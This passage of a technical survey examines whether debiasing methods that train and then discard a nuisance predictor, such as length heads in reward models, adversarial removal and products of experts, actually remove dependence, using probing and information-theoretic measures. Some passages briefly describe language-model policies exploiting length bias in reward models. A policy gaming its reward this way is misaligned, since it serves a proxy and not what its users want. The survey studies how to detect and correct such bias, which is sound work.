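# Does training a nuisance predictor and then discarding it remove dependence on the nuisance?

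## The train-then-discard pattern and what it would mean for dependence to be gone

A machine-learning model uses whatever in its training data helps it predict, including variables its designers want it to ignore. A classifier that sorts tweets by mood may rely on signs of the author's gender, and a model that grades written answers may favour long ones. Such an unwanted variable is called a nuisance (N), and the quantity the model should predict is its target (Y). One family of remedies trains a component to predict the nuisance as well as it can, and trains the rest of the model alongside or around this component. The developers then delete the nuisance predictor, keep the rest, and hope that the model no longer depends on the nuisance.

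One example comes from reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Human raters often prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to give longer answers higher scores and policies learn to be verbose. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two heads, each a single linear layer that reads the same internal vector and returns a score. Training fits the two scores together to the human preferences, while rewarding one head for correlating with response length and penalising the other for doing so. *ODIN* discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy receives only the other head's score.

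The quality head and the length head apply weights w_Q and w_L to the same internal vector z. During training the full score is w_Q·z + w_L·z, and after the length head is discarded it is w_Q·z. Discarding the head doesn't change the z that each response produces, so anyone who has the vectors and the lengths can fit a replacement for w_L by ordinary regression.

An encoder h maps an input X to a representation Z = h(X), which is kept. A head c maps Z to the output f(X) = c(Z), and a separate predictor a predicts the nuisance N from Z. How much information Z contains about N depends on h and the data, so discarding the nuisance predictor does not change it, whatever the architecture. Any removal of that information must happen during training, while the predictor is still attached, or through a deliberate edit of Z. The designs therefore differ most in how the nuisance predictor affects the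 encoder during training.

### What the nuisance predictor does to the encoder

Neural networks learn in small steps that lower a loss, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction of each step. A nuisance predictor has its own loss, and designers must decide what happens to the gradient of that loss where it would flow back into the encoder.

In adversarial training it flows back with its sign reversed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used this design to try to hide the race, gender and age of Twitter users from classifiers of their tweets. Between the encoder and the nuisance predictor (the adversary) they placed a layer g that passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. All three components then minimise one expression:

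loss(c(h(x)), y) + loss(a(g(h(x))), n)

The adversary learns to predict n from the vector, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. λ sets the strength of the reversed gradient. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a related scheme to reward models. A small classifier learns to predict the bias from the reward model's hidden states. The reward model then takes a training step that lowers a classifier-based estimate of how much information those states carry about the bias.

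With a separate bias model, the main encoder receives no gradient from the nuisance. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) describes the common recipe. A weak model, the bias expert, learns to predict the target from the nuisance, either because it sees only nuisance features or because it is too small to learn much else. In a product of experts, the joint prediction is softmax(log p_b + log p_m), where p_b and p_m are the probabilities from the bias expert and the main expert, and training fits this prediction to the labels. When the bias expert confidently predicts the right label, the joint loss is low and the main expert learns little from that example. This changes which examples shape the main expert, but no term in the loss trains its encoder to discard information.

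When a quality head and a length head share an encoder, the length head's gradient reaches the encoder without a sign reversal. Training therefore pushes the encoder to make length easy to read from the shared features z, because this lowers the length head's loss. Discarding the length head afterwards does not remove that information from z. The design only requires that the quality head not respond to it.

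Concept erasure edits the representation Z without changing the encoder. The best-known method, from *LEACE* (2023), uses labelled examples to find the part of the vector that varies with the concept, then subtracts that part from every vector before passing it to the rest of the model. This changes Z itself, but how much dependence it removes depends on whether the nuisance was encoded only in the subtracted part.

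Some similar debiasing methods fall outside the pattern because they keep the nuisance predictor. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for steps of mathematical reasoning together with an estimator of length bias, then subtracts the estimator's output when scoring. The reward model itself can remain sensitive to length, provided the correction is accurate. A developer who has discarded the estimator can no longer make this correction.

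### Five meanings of "no dependence"

Debiasing papers use "independent", "invariant", "disentangled" and "decorrelated" for very different conditions. The table lists five of them. In the last row, X(n) is the input as it would have been if the nuisance had taken the value n and everything else had stayed the same.

| Meaning | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation of the output | Cov(f(X), N) = 0 | Any dependence that does not follow a straight line |
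| Linear guardedness | The mean of Z is the same for every value of N | Differences in spread or shape between the groups |
| Marginal independence | The whole distribution of Z is the same for every value of N | Dependence among cases with equal Y; effects that cancel |
| Conditional independence | Among cases with the same Y, the distribution of Z is the same for every value of N | Whatever Y itself reveals about N |
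| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for all n and n′ | Information about N that Z holds and the output ignores |

Zero correlation is the weakest sense in which dependence could be gone. Suppose response lengths, measured from their average, are −1, 0 and 1, each equally common, and the score is the square of the length. The scores are then 1, 0 and 1, and the products of length and score are −1, 0 and 1. The lengths and the products both average zero, so the covariance is zero, even though length completely determines the score. A training penalty on the Pearson correlation, which measures straight-line association, would therefore not correct this dependence. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's can detect curved relationships that only rise or only fall, but they are also exactly zero in this example.

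Linear guardedness is a requirement on the representation Z rather than on the output. *LEACE* defines Z as linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear function of Z predicts N with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that this is equivalent to every nuisance group having the same mean vector, which means that each component of Z has zero covariance with N. Equal means imply guardedness because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each vector with its group mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, and when the means are equal, this replacement makes the predictor constant. Any linear head on a guarded representation therefore has an output uncorrelated with N. A nonlinear head may still recover N. For example, suppose Z is 0 when N = 0, and is −1 or 1 with equal chance when N = 1. Both groups have mean zero, so Z is linearly guarded, but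 Z² equals N.

Marginal independence closes that gap, because two groups with the same distribution have the same mean for every function, including squares. It also extends to the output, because processing Z cannot add information, so the output contains no more information about N than Z does. Li and colleagues rely on this inequality when they penalise information in the hidden states to control the score. But the guarantee covers only the label used. Their classifier predicts which of two responses is longer, because the exact number of tokens proved hard to predict from the hidden states. A representation could be independent of that binary label and still encode the size of the difference.

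From here on, the conditions are not ordered by strength. When N and Y are associated in the data, conditional independence is neither stronger nor weaker than marginal independence. In one experiment, Elazar and Goldberg built a set of tweets in which men wrote 80 per cent of the positive ones and women wrote 80 per cent of the negative ones. A representation that held only a tweet's sentiment would satisfy conditional independence, yet anyone could use it to guess the author's gender four times out of five. Making it marginally independent of gender would require removing the sentiment too. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a linear version of this for binary labels. When nuisance and target are associated, a representation that keeps any linear signal about the target cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each target class.

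Counterfactual invariance requires that a predictor's output for each individual input stay the same when only the nuisance N changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* to formalize stress tests in which a tester changes an irrelevant detail of a text and checks whether the prediction changes. Nobody observes the same text with a different nuisance value and all else equal, so they worked out which patterns an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, which depend on how the data arose. If the target Y causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion of a film affects the wording of the review, the output of an invariant predictor is independent of N given Y. If the text causes the target, as the wording of a review affects how many helpfulness votes it gets, and N and Y are linked by a common cause with no selection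 of the sample, the output is independent of N without conditioning on Y.

The reverse inference fails, because scores can be independent of length even when changing an answer's length changes its score. A reward model could add a point to long answers and subtract one from short answers when the prompt is about programming, and do the opposite when the prompt is casual. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common among long and short answers, scores have the same distribution at both lengths, so they are statistically independent of length. Padding a short answer into a long one still changes its score by two points, up or down depending on the prompt. Veitch and colleagues explain that independence constrains only the distribution of scores, while invariance requires each individual score to stay the same when the nuisance changes. They add that values of the nuisance missing from the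 training data, or a common cause missing from the analysis, can also hide a real effect.

### Encoded and used

A representation *encodes* the nuisance if some function of it predicts N better than chance. A model *uses* the nuisance if changing N alone changes the output. Linear guardedness and the two independence conditions, applied to Z, concern encoding, while counterfactual invariance concerns use. Correlation between output and nuisance is neither encoding nor use. For example, the scores of a reward model that judged only correctness would still correlate with length on data where correct answers tended to be longer.

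Language models regularly encode information that they do not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model had to report one of several competing values and gave the wrong one. In one setting, a linear classifier could still read the correct value from the model's final layer on those trials, with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares encoding and use in four models. In all four, the broader category a concept belongs to was linearly readable, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. The directions that encoded the category varied much more in how strongly they influenced the models' word predictions, and in Qwen3 14B reasonable accuracy often went with weak influence.

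A reward model whose representation contains length information does not necessarily reward length, because its head may ignore that information. But a later head, or further training, could still make use of it. A representation from which nobody can read the nuisance seems safer, and *LEACE* argues that a model with such a representation cannot be using the concept, because causal dependence is a kind of statistical dependence. This is a sound working assumption, but the example of programming and casual prompts is an exception, because the score there depends causally on length yet carries no information about it. Such exact cancellation is presumably rare, but partial cancellation may not be, and an audit that averages over kinds of prompt will then understate the effect within each. Testing whether a model uses the nuisance therefore requires changing the nuisance and observing the output.

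For reward models, a further claim is that a policy trained on the score will not exploit the nuisance. Auditors measure bias on a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that score well, and its new outputs, the policy-induced distribution, may look unlike anything in the audit. For example, a score can be unaffected by length within the audited range but change sharply with length outside it.

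### Reading the nuisance from frozen vectors

The standard way to measure encoding is with a probe. An auditor freezes the encoder, runs labelled inputs through it, trains a new classifier to predict N from the resulting vectors, and measures its accuracy on held-out inputs. The classifier has to be new because low accuracy from the nuisance predictor used in training is ambiguous. The nuisance may be gone, or the encoder may only have learned to defeat that particular predictor. In an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg, the adversary used in training scored 49.0 per cent on a balanced two-way choice, which is about chance, while a new network of the same architecture reached 56.0 per cent on the same vectors.

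It is natural to compare a probe's accuracy with chance, but a probe can beat chance by using something correlated with the nuisance. In the tweets where gender was correlated with sentiment, a probe could predict gender with about 80 per cent accuracy from sentiment alone, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probe on data in which the two were unrelated. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of grammar, where a probe may identify words and infer the grammatical category from them, because most words belong mainly to one category.

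A probe may also beat chance through memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early neural text encoder. They then trained identical probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed on the control only by recognising words and remembering their tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe, so the hidden-layer probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation.

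Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that are too capable, and recent work tailors the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An audit for length or gender needs similar care, because if the same authors or prompts appear in the training and test data, a probe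 can do well by identifying them and reusing their labels. He and colleagues avoid this by dividing their data so that no person or patient appears in both sets.

### Why a failed probe proves little

Probe results are lopsided as evidence, and a short derivation shows why. Mutual information, I(Z; N), measures in bits how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about N:

I(Z; N) = H(N) − H(N | Z)

H(N) is the entropy of the nuisance, the uncertainty before anyone looks at Z, and H(N | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, since it requires the true probabilities p of N given Z. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q, and its average loss (the cross-entropy, in bits) splits into two parts:

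loss = H(N | Z) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(N | Z), and therefore

I(Z; N) ≥ H(N) − loss

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. For a nuisance with two equally common values, H(N) is 1 bit. A loss of 0.9 bits on fresh data therefore shows that Z carries at least 0.1 bit about the nuisance. A loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any Z. Most software reports the loss in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.693. Accuracy also gives a lower bound. An accuracy of 56 per cent on a balanced two-way choice guarantees about 0.01 bit per tweet, and the true amount may be far larger.

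The bound can miss all of the information that is present. In the example where Z is 0 for one group and −1 or 1 for the other, the best linear probe has a loss of 1 bit, while a probe that squares its input has zero loss and recovers the full bit. He and colleagues point out that, after linear erasure, a fully trained linear probe must output a constant on the data used to fit *LEACE*, so its chance-level performance there is guaranteed by construction. Testing a probe on held-out data is more informative, but it doesn't show what a nonlinear probe would find, or what any probe would find among cases with the same target.

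The strongest available probe gives the tightest bound, because a better probe has a smaller divergence term. Pimentel and colleagues therefore favour the strongest probe and reject the worry behind control tasks, arguing that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it. This seems right for an audit of removal, because restricting the probe to keep it selective makes the auditor more likely to miss nuisance information that remains. Hewitt and Liang's check instead tests whether the representation itself organises the property so that a simple probe could extract it.

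Pimentel and colleagues argue that if an encoder gives every sentence its own vector, however slightly different from the rest, the vector contains all the information in the sentence. Response length is a fixed function of the text. By this reasoning, any encoder that never maps two responses of different lengths to the same point preserves all the information about length, so nearly every network in use will fail to make its representations marginally independent of length. Training can still change how hard that information is to extract.

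### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that difficulty in bits. In their setup, a sender has both the vectors and the nuisance labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit enough bits for the receiver to know every label. Without using the vectors, sending n labels with K possible values takes n·log₂K bits, the length of the uniform code. If the vectors help to predict the labels, the message can be shorter. Its length must include the bits the receiver needs to obtain the predictor, because the receiver does not start with a trained probe.

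The online code pays for it indirectly:

1. The sender transmits a tiny first block of labels, 0.1 per cent of the data in Voita and Titov's experiments, at the uniform rate.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block, from the same starting point.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predictions, at a cost of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to each true label.
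4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with larger blocks until no labels remain.

If the nuisance is easy to extract from the vectors, the probe predicts well after a few examples, and the later blocks add almost nothing to the message length. A probe that needs thousands of examples to find the nuisance produces a long message even if its final accuracy is excellent. Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to specify the probe's weights to the required precision. The two codes agreed closely in their experiments. Researchers usually report the result as compression, the length of the uniform code divided by the length needed. A message of 5,000 bits for 10,000 balanced yes-or-no labels gives a compression of 2, and a value near 1 means that the probe found almost nothing that shortened the message.

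On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, the measure separated random tags from real parts of speech more clearly than accuracy did. At ELMo's lowest layer, the standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the online code was also longer for the random tags (302 kilobits, against 173). One layer up, the accuracy gap was modest, at 91.9 per cent for the random tags and 97.5 for the real ones, while the codes were 515 and 96 kilobits long.

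Compression is one-sided in the same way as the bound, since the bits saved, relative to a code that already knows how common each label is, can never on average exceed the mutual information. A low score may still mean that the auditor chose the wrong kind of probe, and a high score does not show that the model uses what the probe found. For debiasing, compression is useful for comparing models under one probe, provided the baseline is suitable. Mendelson and Belinkov measured compression for a well-known nuisance in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nuisance was whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. BERT, a widely used text encoder, gave a compression of 1.4 with random weights, 1.9 after general pretraining, and 3.2 after ordinary training on the task without debiasing. The nuisance can be partly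 predicted from even an untrained encoder's output, and training on the task makes it easier to extract, so the right baseline for a debiased model is 3.2.

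## Adversarial training: an encoder that learns to defeat a nuisance classifier

Adversarial removal began as a way to make a model work on data from a new source, or domain, where no labels are available. In 2015 Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed training the encoder against a classifier that tries to tell which domain each example came from. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trace the idea to an older bound on the error of a predictor f in the new domain:

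error_new(f) ≤ error_old(f) + ½d + e*

The term d measures how much the disagreement between pairs of predictors from a chosen class differs across the two domains. The term e* is the lowest combined error that a single predictor from that class can reach on both domains. An encoder reduces d by making the domains harder for predictors in that class to distinguish, even if some other classifier can still tell them apart.

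Fairness researchers adopted the technique for a more demanding purpose. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey wanted decisions that do not depend on a sensitive variable such as gender or race. They also considered how to give data to a third party without letting it work out the sensitive variable. The third party can use any classifier, so a representation that defeats only one class of predictors is no longer enough.

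### The objective and one training step

With the encoder h, task head c and adversary a from the previous section, the objective is

min over h and c, max over a: loss(c(h(x)), y) − λ·loss(a(h(x)), n)

The adversary raises this expression by lowering its own loss, and the encoder lowers the expression by raising the adversary's loss. Standard training software only minimises, so the gradient-reversal layer g supplies the opposite sign for the encoder. One training step then goes as follows:

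1. In the forward pass, the encoder computes z = h(x). The head predicts the target from z, and the adversary predicts the nuisance from g(z), which equals z.
2. In the backward pass, the head and the adversary each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss. The reversal layer does not affect either adjustment.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to z reaches the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), one of many recent papers to use the layer, writes its derivative as −λ times the identity matrix.
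4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the gradient of the task loss and adjusts its weights to follow the sum.

For example, suppose z is the single number 0.5, and the adversary assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), or 0.73, to the nuisance being 1. If the true value is 1, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to z is (0.73 − 1) × 2, or −0.54. Ordinary training would raise z and so increase that probability. With λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.54 instead, and a step of size 1 moves z to −0.04, just across the adversary's decision boundary at z = 0.

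Setting λ to zero stops the adversary from influencing the encoder, and a large λ lets the reversed gradient outweigh the task gradient. Some developers multiply the adversary's loss by λ instead of putting λ inside the gradient reversal layer, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) do in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but under plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a small λ also slows the adversary's learning.

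### What a perfect adversary would force

As with a probe, an adversary's loss on a fixed encoder is lowest when its predictions equal the true probabilities, and it then equals H(N | Z). If the adversary were always at this optimum, the encoder and head would be minimising

task loss − λ·H(N | Z) = task loss + λ·I(Z; N) − λ·H(N)

The last term depends only on the data, so training would penalise the mutual information between Z and N directly. The penalty is zero only when Z and N are marginally independent. If target and nuisance are unrelated in the data, an encoder could reach zero penalty and still keep all its information about the target. If they are associated, a finite λ gives a compromise between the two terms.

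Even a perfect adversary would not guarantee independence conditional on the target. Elazar and Goldberg prove that, on their balanced data, a representation that hides the nuisance makes the output independent of it. They also argue that the classifier's error rates must then be equal across groups, but this does not follow. Suppose a classifier labels as positive 90 per cent of men's positive tweets and 30 per cent of their negative ones, and 70 and 50 per cent of women's. If positive and negative tweets are equally common in each group, 60 per cent of each group's tweets are labelled positive, so the output is independent of gender although the error rates differ. An adversary that received the target along with Z would penalise this conditional dependence.

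### How an encoder can defeat the adversary and keep the information

As with any probe, a real adversary's loss is H(N | Z) plus a divergence term, and an equal increase in either term improves the encoder's objective by the same amount. The objective can therefore improve because Z contains less information about the nuisance, which raises H(N | Z), or only because this adversary extracts that information less well, which raises the divergence.

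One reason an adversary can miss dependence on the nuisance is limited capacity. In the earlier example, where Z is 0 for one group and −1 or 1 with equal chance for the other, a linear adversary cannot get a lower loss than a constant guess. Its gradient therefore does not push the encoder to change Z, even though Z reveals the group completely.

Divergence also arises when the adversary lags behind the encoder, and this can happen however flexible the adversary is. Suppose the encoder places one group at the point z on a line and the other at −z, and the adversary predicts the group with a single weight w, giving the first group a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wu)) at a point u. Leave the task aside and let both learn in very small steps. With s = 1/(1 + e^(wz)), the rates of change are

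- s·z for the adversary's weight w
- −λ·s·w for the encoder's position z

The quantity λw² + z² then changes at the rate 2λ·w·s·z − 2z·λ·s·w, which is zero, so the pair (w, z) circles the origin forever. The two groups coincide only when z crosses zero, and at every other moment a new classifier could separate them perfectly. The adversary classifies every example correctly while w and z have the same sign and incorrectly while their signs differ. On a small circle these periods are about equally long, so its accuracy averages 50 per cent. If the adversary were retrained fully before each small encoder step, w would always have the same sign as z, and the encoder would move the groups together.

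Roy and Boddeti, in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019), identify a related flaw in the objective. When training stops short of equilibrium, an encoder that maximises the adversary's loss favours predictions that are confidently wrong. An adversary that gives the true group a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.69 when it gives both groups equal probability, but swapping its two labels produces an excellent classifier. Their alternative trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. In the example above, this would pull z towards zero and never past it. This addresses the cycling, but it still measures uncertainty using only one particular adversary.

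There is also a theoretical reason to expect the encoder to hide the nuisance more than remove it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) proves that no layer of a deterministic network loses information about the nuisance if different inputs always give different outputs, as Pimentel and colleagues argued about encoders. In such a network, the adversary can change only the divergence, whatever the value of λ. The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision, activation functions such as tanh that never give two inputs the same output, and weight matrices that send no direction to zero. It doesn't cover networks that add noise, round heavily or use the common ReLU activation, which maps all negative numbers to zero. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searches for the best attacking classifier.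 They concluded that deterministic methods without heavy rounding have serious problems removing sensitive information.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much information about the nuisance can remain after an encoder defeats its adversary. Their encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and its final output was a vector of 300 numbers. The task head and the adversary each had one hidden layer of the same size. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis from the text for the first task and the mentions for the second.

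For race, they used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, with labels that an earlier project had inferred from the author's location and choice of words. For gender and age, they used about the same number of tweets from 436 users whom annotators had labelled. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would be right half the time for both the task and the nuisance. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the adversary's architecture, on the same training tweets. They call this the worst case for the attacker because adversarial training had been removing the attribute from those same tweets.

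Without adversarial training, an attacker recovered race with 64.5 per cent accuracy from the sentiment encoder and 71.5 per cent from the mention encoder. An encoder trained directly to predict race reached 83.9 per cent, so much of the race signal was still readable even though the other two had been trained on unrelated tasks with balanced data. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell and then fluctuated around 50 per cent. After 50 passes through the data on the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0 per cent and the new attacker 56.0 per cent. On the mention task, the attacker reached 63.1 per cent.

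Adversarial training therefore removed 59 per cent of the attacker's advantage over guessing on the sentiment task and 39 per cent on the mention task. It removed less of the advantage for gender, where the attacker's accuracy fell from 60.1 to 58.5 per cent, and for age, where it fell from 59.4 to 57.3. Main-task accuracy fell slightly for sentiment, from 67.4 to 64.7 per cent, and did not fall for mention on the race data.

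Elazar and Goldberg then checked whether the encoder had overfitted by hiding the attribute only in its training tweets. They trained attackers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the remaining tenth. Accuracy ranged from 58.1 to 64.3 per cent across the four combinations of task and attribute, so the attackers could recover the attribute even from tweets used throughout adversarial training. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker on the sentiment encoder was more accurate than before, at 59.7 per cent.

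Rare words seem to explain part of the failure. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and collected the tweets whose author's race at least nine of the ten attackers identified correctly. Words in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The encoder gets few adversarial updates for a rare word, so the word's association with one group can remain. But most of the leakage came from the LSTM, the part of the encoder that combines words. The attacker scored 59.3 per cent when they joined unprotected word vectors to the LSTM of a well-protected encoder, and 67.8 per cent when they joined protected word vectors to an unprotected LSTM.

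### Whether the recovered information carries over to new data

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) challenged the earlier attacker results. They repeated the gender and age experiments and added test tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. On these tweets, attackers scored 53.7 per cent for gender and 53.5 per cent for age after adversarial training, which is still above chance.

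They then applied the same attackers to other samples. On newly collected tweets by 100 authors, accuracy for gender was 52.6 per cent, which did not differ significantly from chance. On another Twitter dataset it was 50.7 per cent, and on hotel reviews and social media posts the attackers did no better than guessing for gender or age. An exception was age on blogs, where accuracy was 55.1 per cent. Attackers trained on encoders that had no adversary also mostly failed to transfer. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

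This is a serious objection to treating the gender and age figures as evidence of a general bias, but it does less to show that the information is absent. Barrett and colleagues applied their attackers to the new samples without retraining them, so the result shows that the link between the vectors and the attribute differs from sample to sample. An attacker trained on the new sample might find another link. They also did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg reported their largest effects and their result on new tweets. However, the race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so race was unusually easy to predict from text. Barrett and colleagues accept the earlier paper's main point that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

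### Stronger adversaries

The adversary may have been too weak or poorly trained. In the derivation above, a perfect adversary penalises all the information, and in the circling example a fully retrained one brings the groups together. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen theirs by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varying λ between 0.5 and 5, and training up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent. For the larger adversaries and the other values of λ, it shows only the best result.

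| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One, best larger size | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One, best other λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five at once | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

These remedies helped, but not reliably. For race, no larger adversary and no other λ improved on the standard setting. For age, the best of the larger adversaries had 500 hidden units, but with 5,000 the attacker scored 60.2 per cent, slightly higher than with no adversary. The best results also make the method look better than it is, because a developer would have to run an attacker on every version to know which to keep.

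Greater adversarial pressure also made training unstable. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50 per cent, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Combining the remedies did not improve the results further. On a version of the sentiment data in which race and sentiment were associated, one standard adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5 to 60.6 per cent, and every larger adversary reduced it by less. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6 per cent, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent, from 79.5 with no adversary.

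Paul and colleagues trained a model to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity, while an adversary learned to identify the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the data series the sample came from. To keep the adversary from lagging behind the encoder, they updated it five times in each training step and the encoder's adversarial part only twice. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as it should if the encoder was hiding these attributes. But a logistic regression trained afterwards on the frozen vectors still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose, though not steadily.

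Paul and colleagues mention limited adversary capacity as a possible cause. This is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because their adversary had several layers and was more flexible than the linear probe that later succeeded. They also mention attributes correlated with age, which seems more plausible. If some data series contain older mice than others, a vector that predicts age well must contain some information about the series. Part of what the probe found may therefore be age itself, which no adversary could remove without harming the predictions.

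Results on medical images are also mixed. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried standard adversarial training at eight different strengths and could still predict patients' sex from the chest X-ray vectors. Training with an ensemble of adversaries brought their probes close to chance but made diagnosis somewhat worse.

So stronger adversaries can close much of the gap in some settings, and the failures do not show that adversarial removal is impossible. But stronger adversaries give weaker support to a guarantee that the nuisance information is gone. A developer can train only finitely many adversaries of limited size, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that later users may have more powerful models than the one that obscured the data. Even when a new attacker scores at chance, its failure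 sets no upper limit on the information that remains.

### Successes measured on the output

Recent studies that report success with adversarial training often measure the model's decisions instead of its representation. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models to score job applicants on a synthetic dataset of 24,000 profiles, using gender-biased scores to simulate biased human decisions. They compared the distributions of scores for men and women, the gender balance of the top 100 candidates, and how many of the best-qualified men and women reached that list. Adversarial training improved fairness mainly when the applicants' biographies still contained names, pronouns and titles. Deleting these cues had already reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 97–99.5 per cent to 74.5–80.2 per cent, depending on the text encoder. They conclude that adversarial training complements this deletion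 but cannot replace it. The comparison is slightly uneven because their selection rule let prediction error rise by up to 30 per cent on the original biographies but only 10 per cent on the edited ones.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) also reports fairer classifications after adversarial training, with a loss of 0.7 to 1.3 per cent in accuracy. Some of its models first score an image for human-readable concepts and then predict its class from those scores.

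These improvements are compatible with the attackers' results because a task head can ignore information that another classifier could still recover. Fairer outputs may be what matters to a developer who will keep that head fixed, but they are much weaker evidence for one who plans to release the vectors.

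## Product of experts: a bias model absorbs the shortcut and is dropped

While adversarial training tries to make the nuisance unreadable, a product of experts tries to ensure that learning it wouldn't lower the kept model's training loss. The method targets shortcuts, nuisances that predict the target in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In natural language inference, for example, the task is to classify whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets and often produced a contradiction by negating the premise, so the word "not" predicts that label. On MNLI, one of these datasets, a BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

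Geoffrey Hinton proposed products of experts in the early 2000s to train several models together by multiplying their probabilities. In 2019 three groups applied the idea to shortcuts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) train the bias expert first, freeze it, and then train the main expert alongside it. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both at once. Its two experts may share an encoder, so it stops the bias expert's gradient before it reaches the shared layers, where it would teach the encoder to represent the shortcut. *BLIND* (2022) also stops the gradient from its bias detector, which takes its input from the main model's encoder.

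### How the main expert's gradient shrinks

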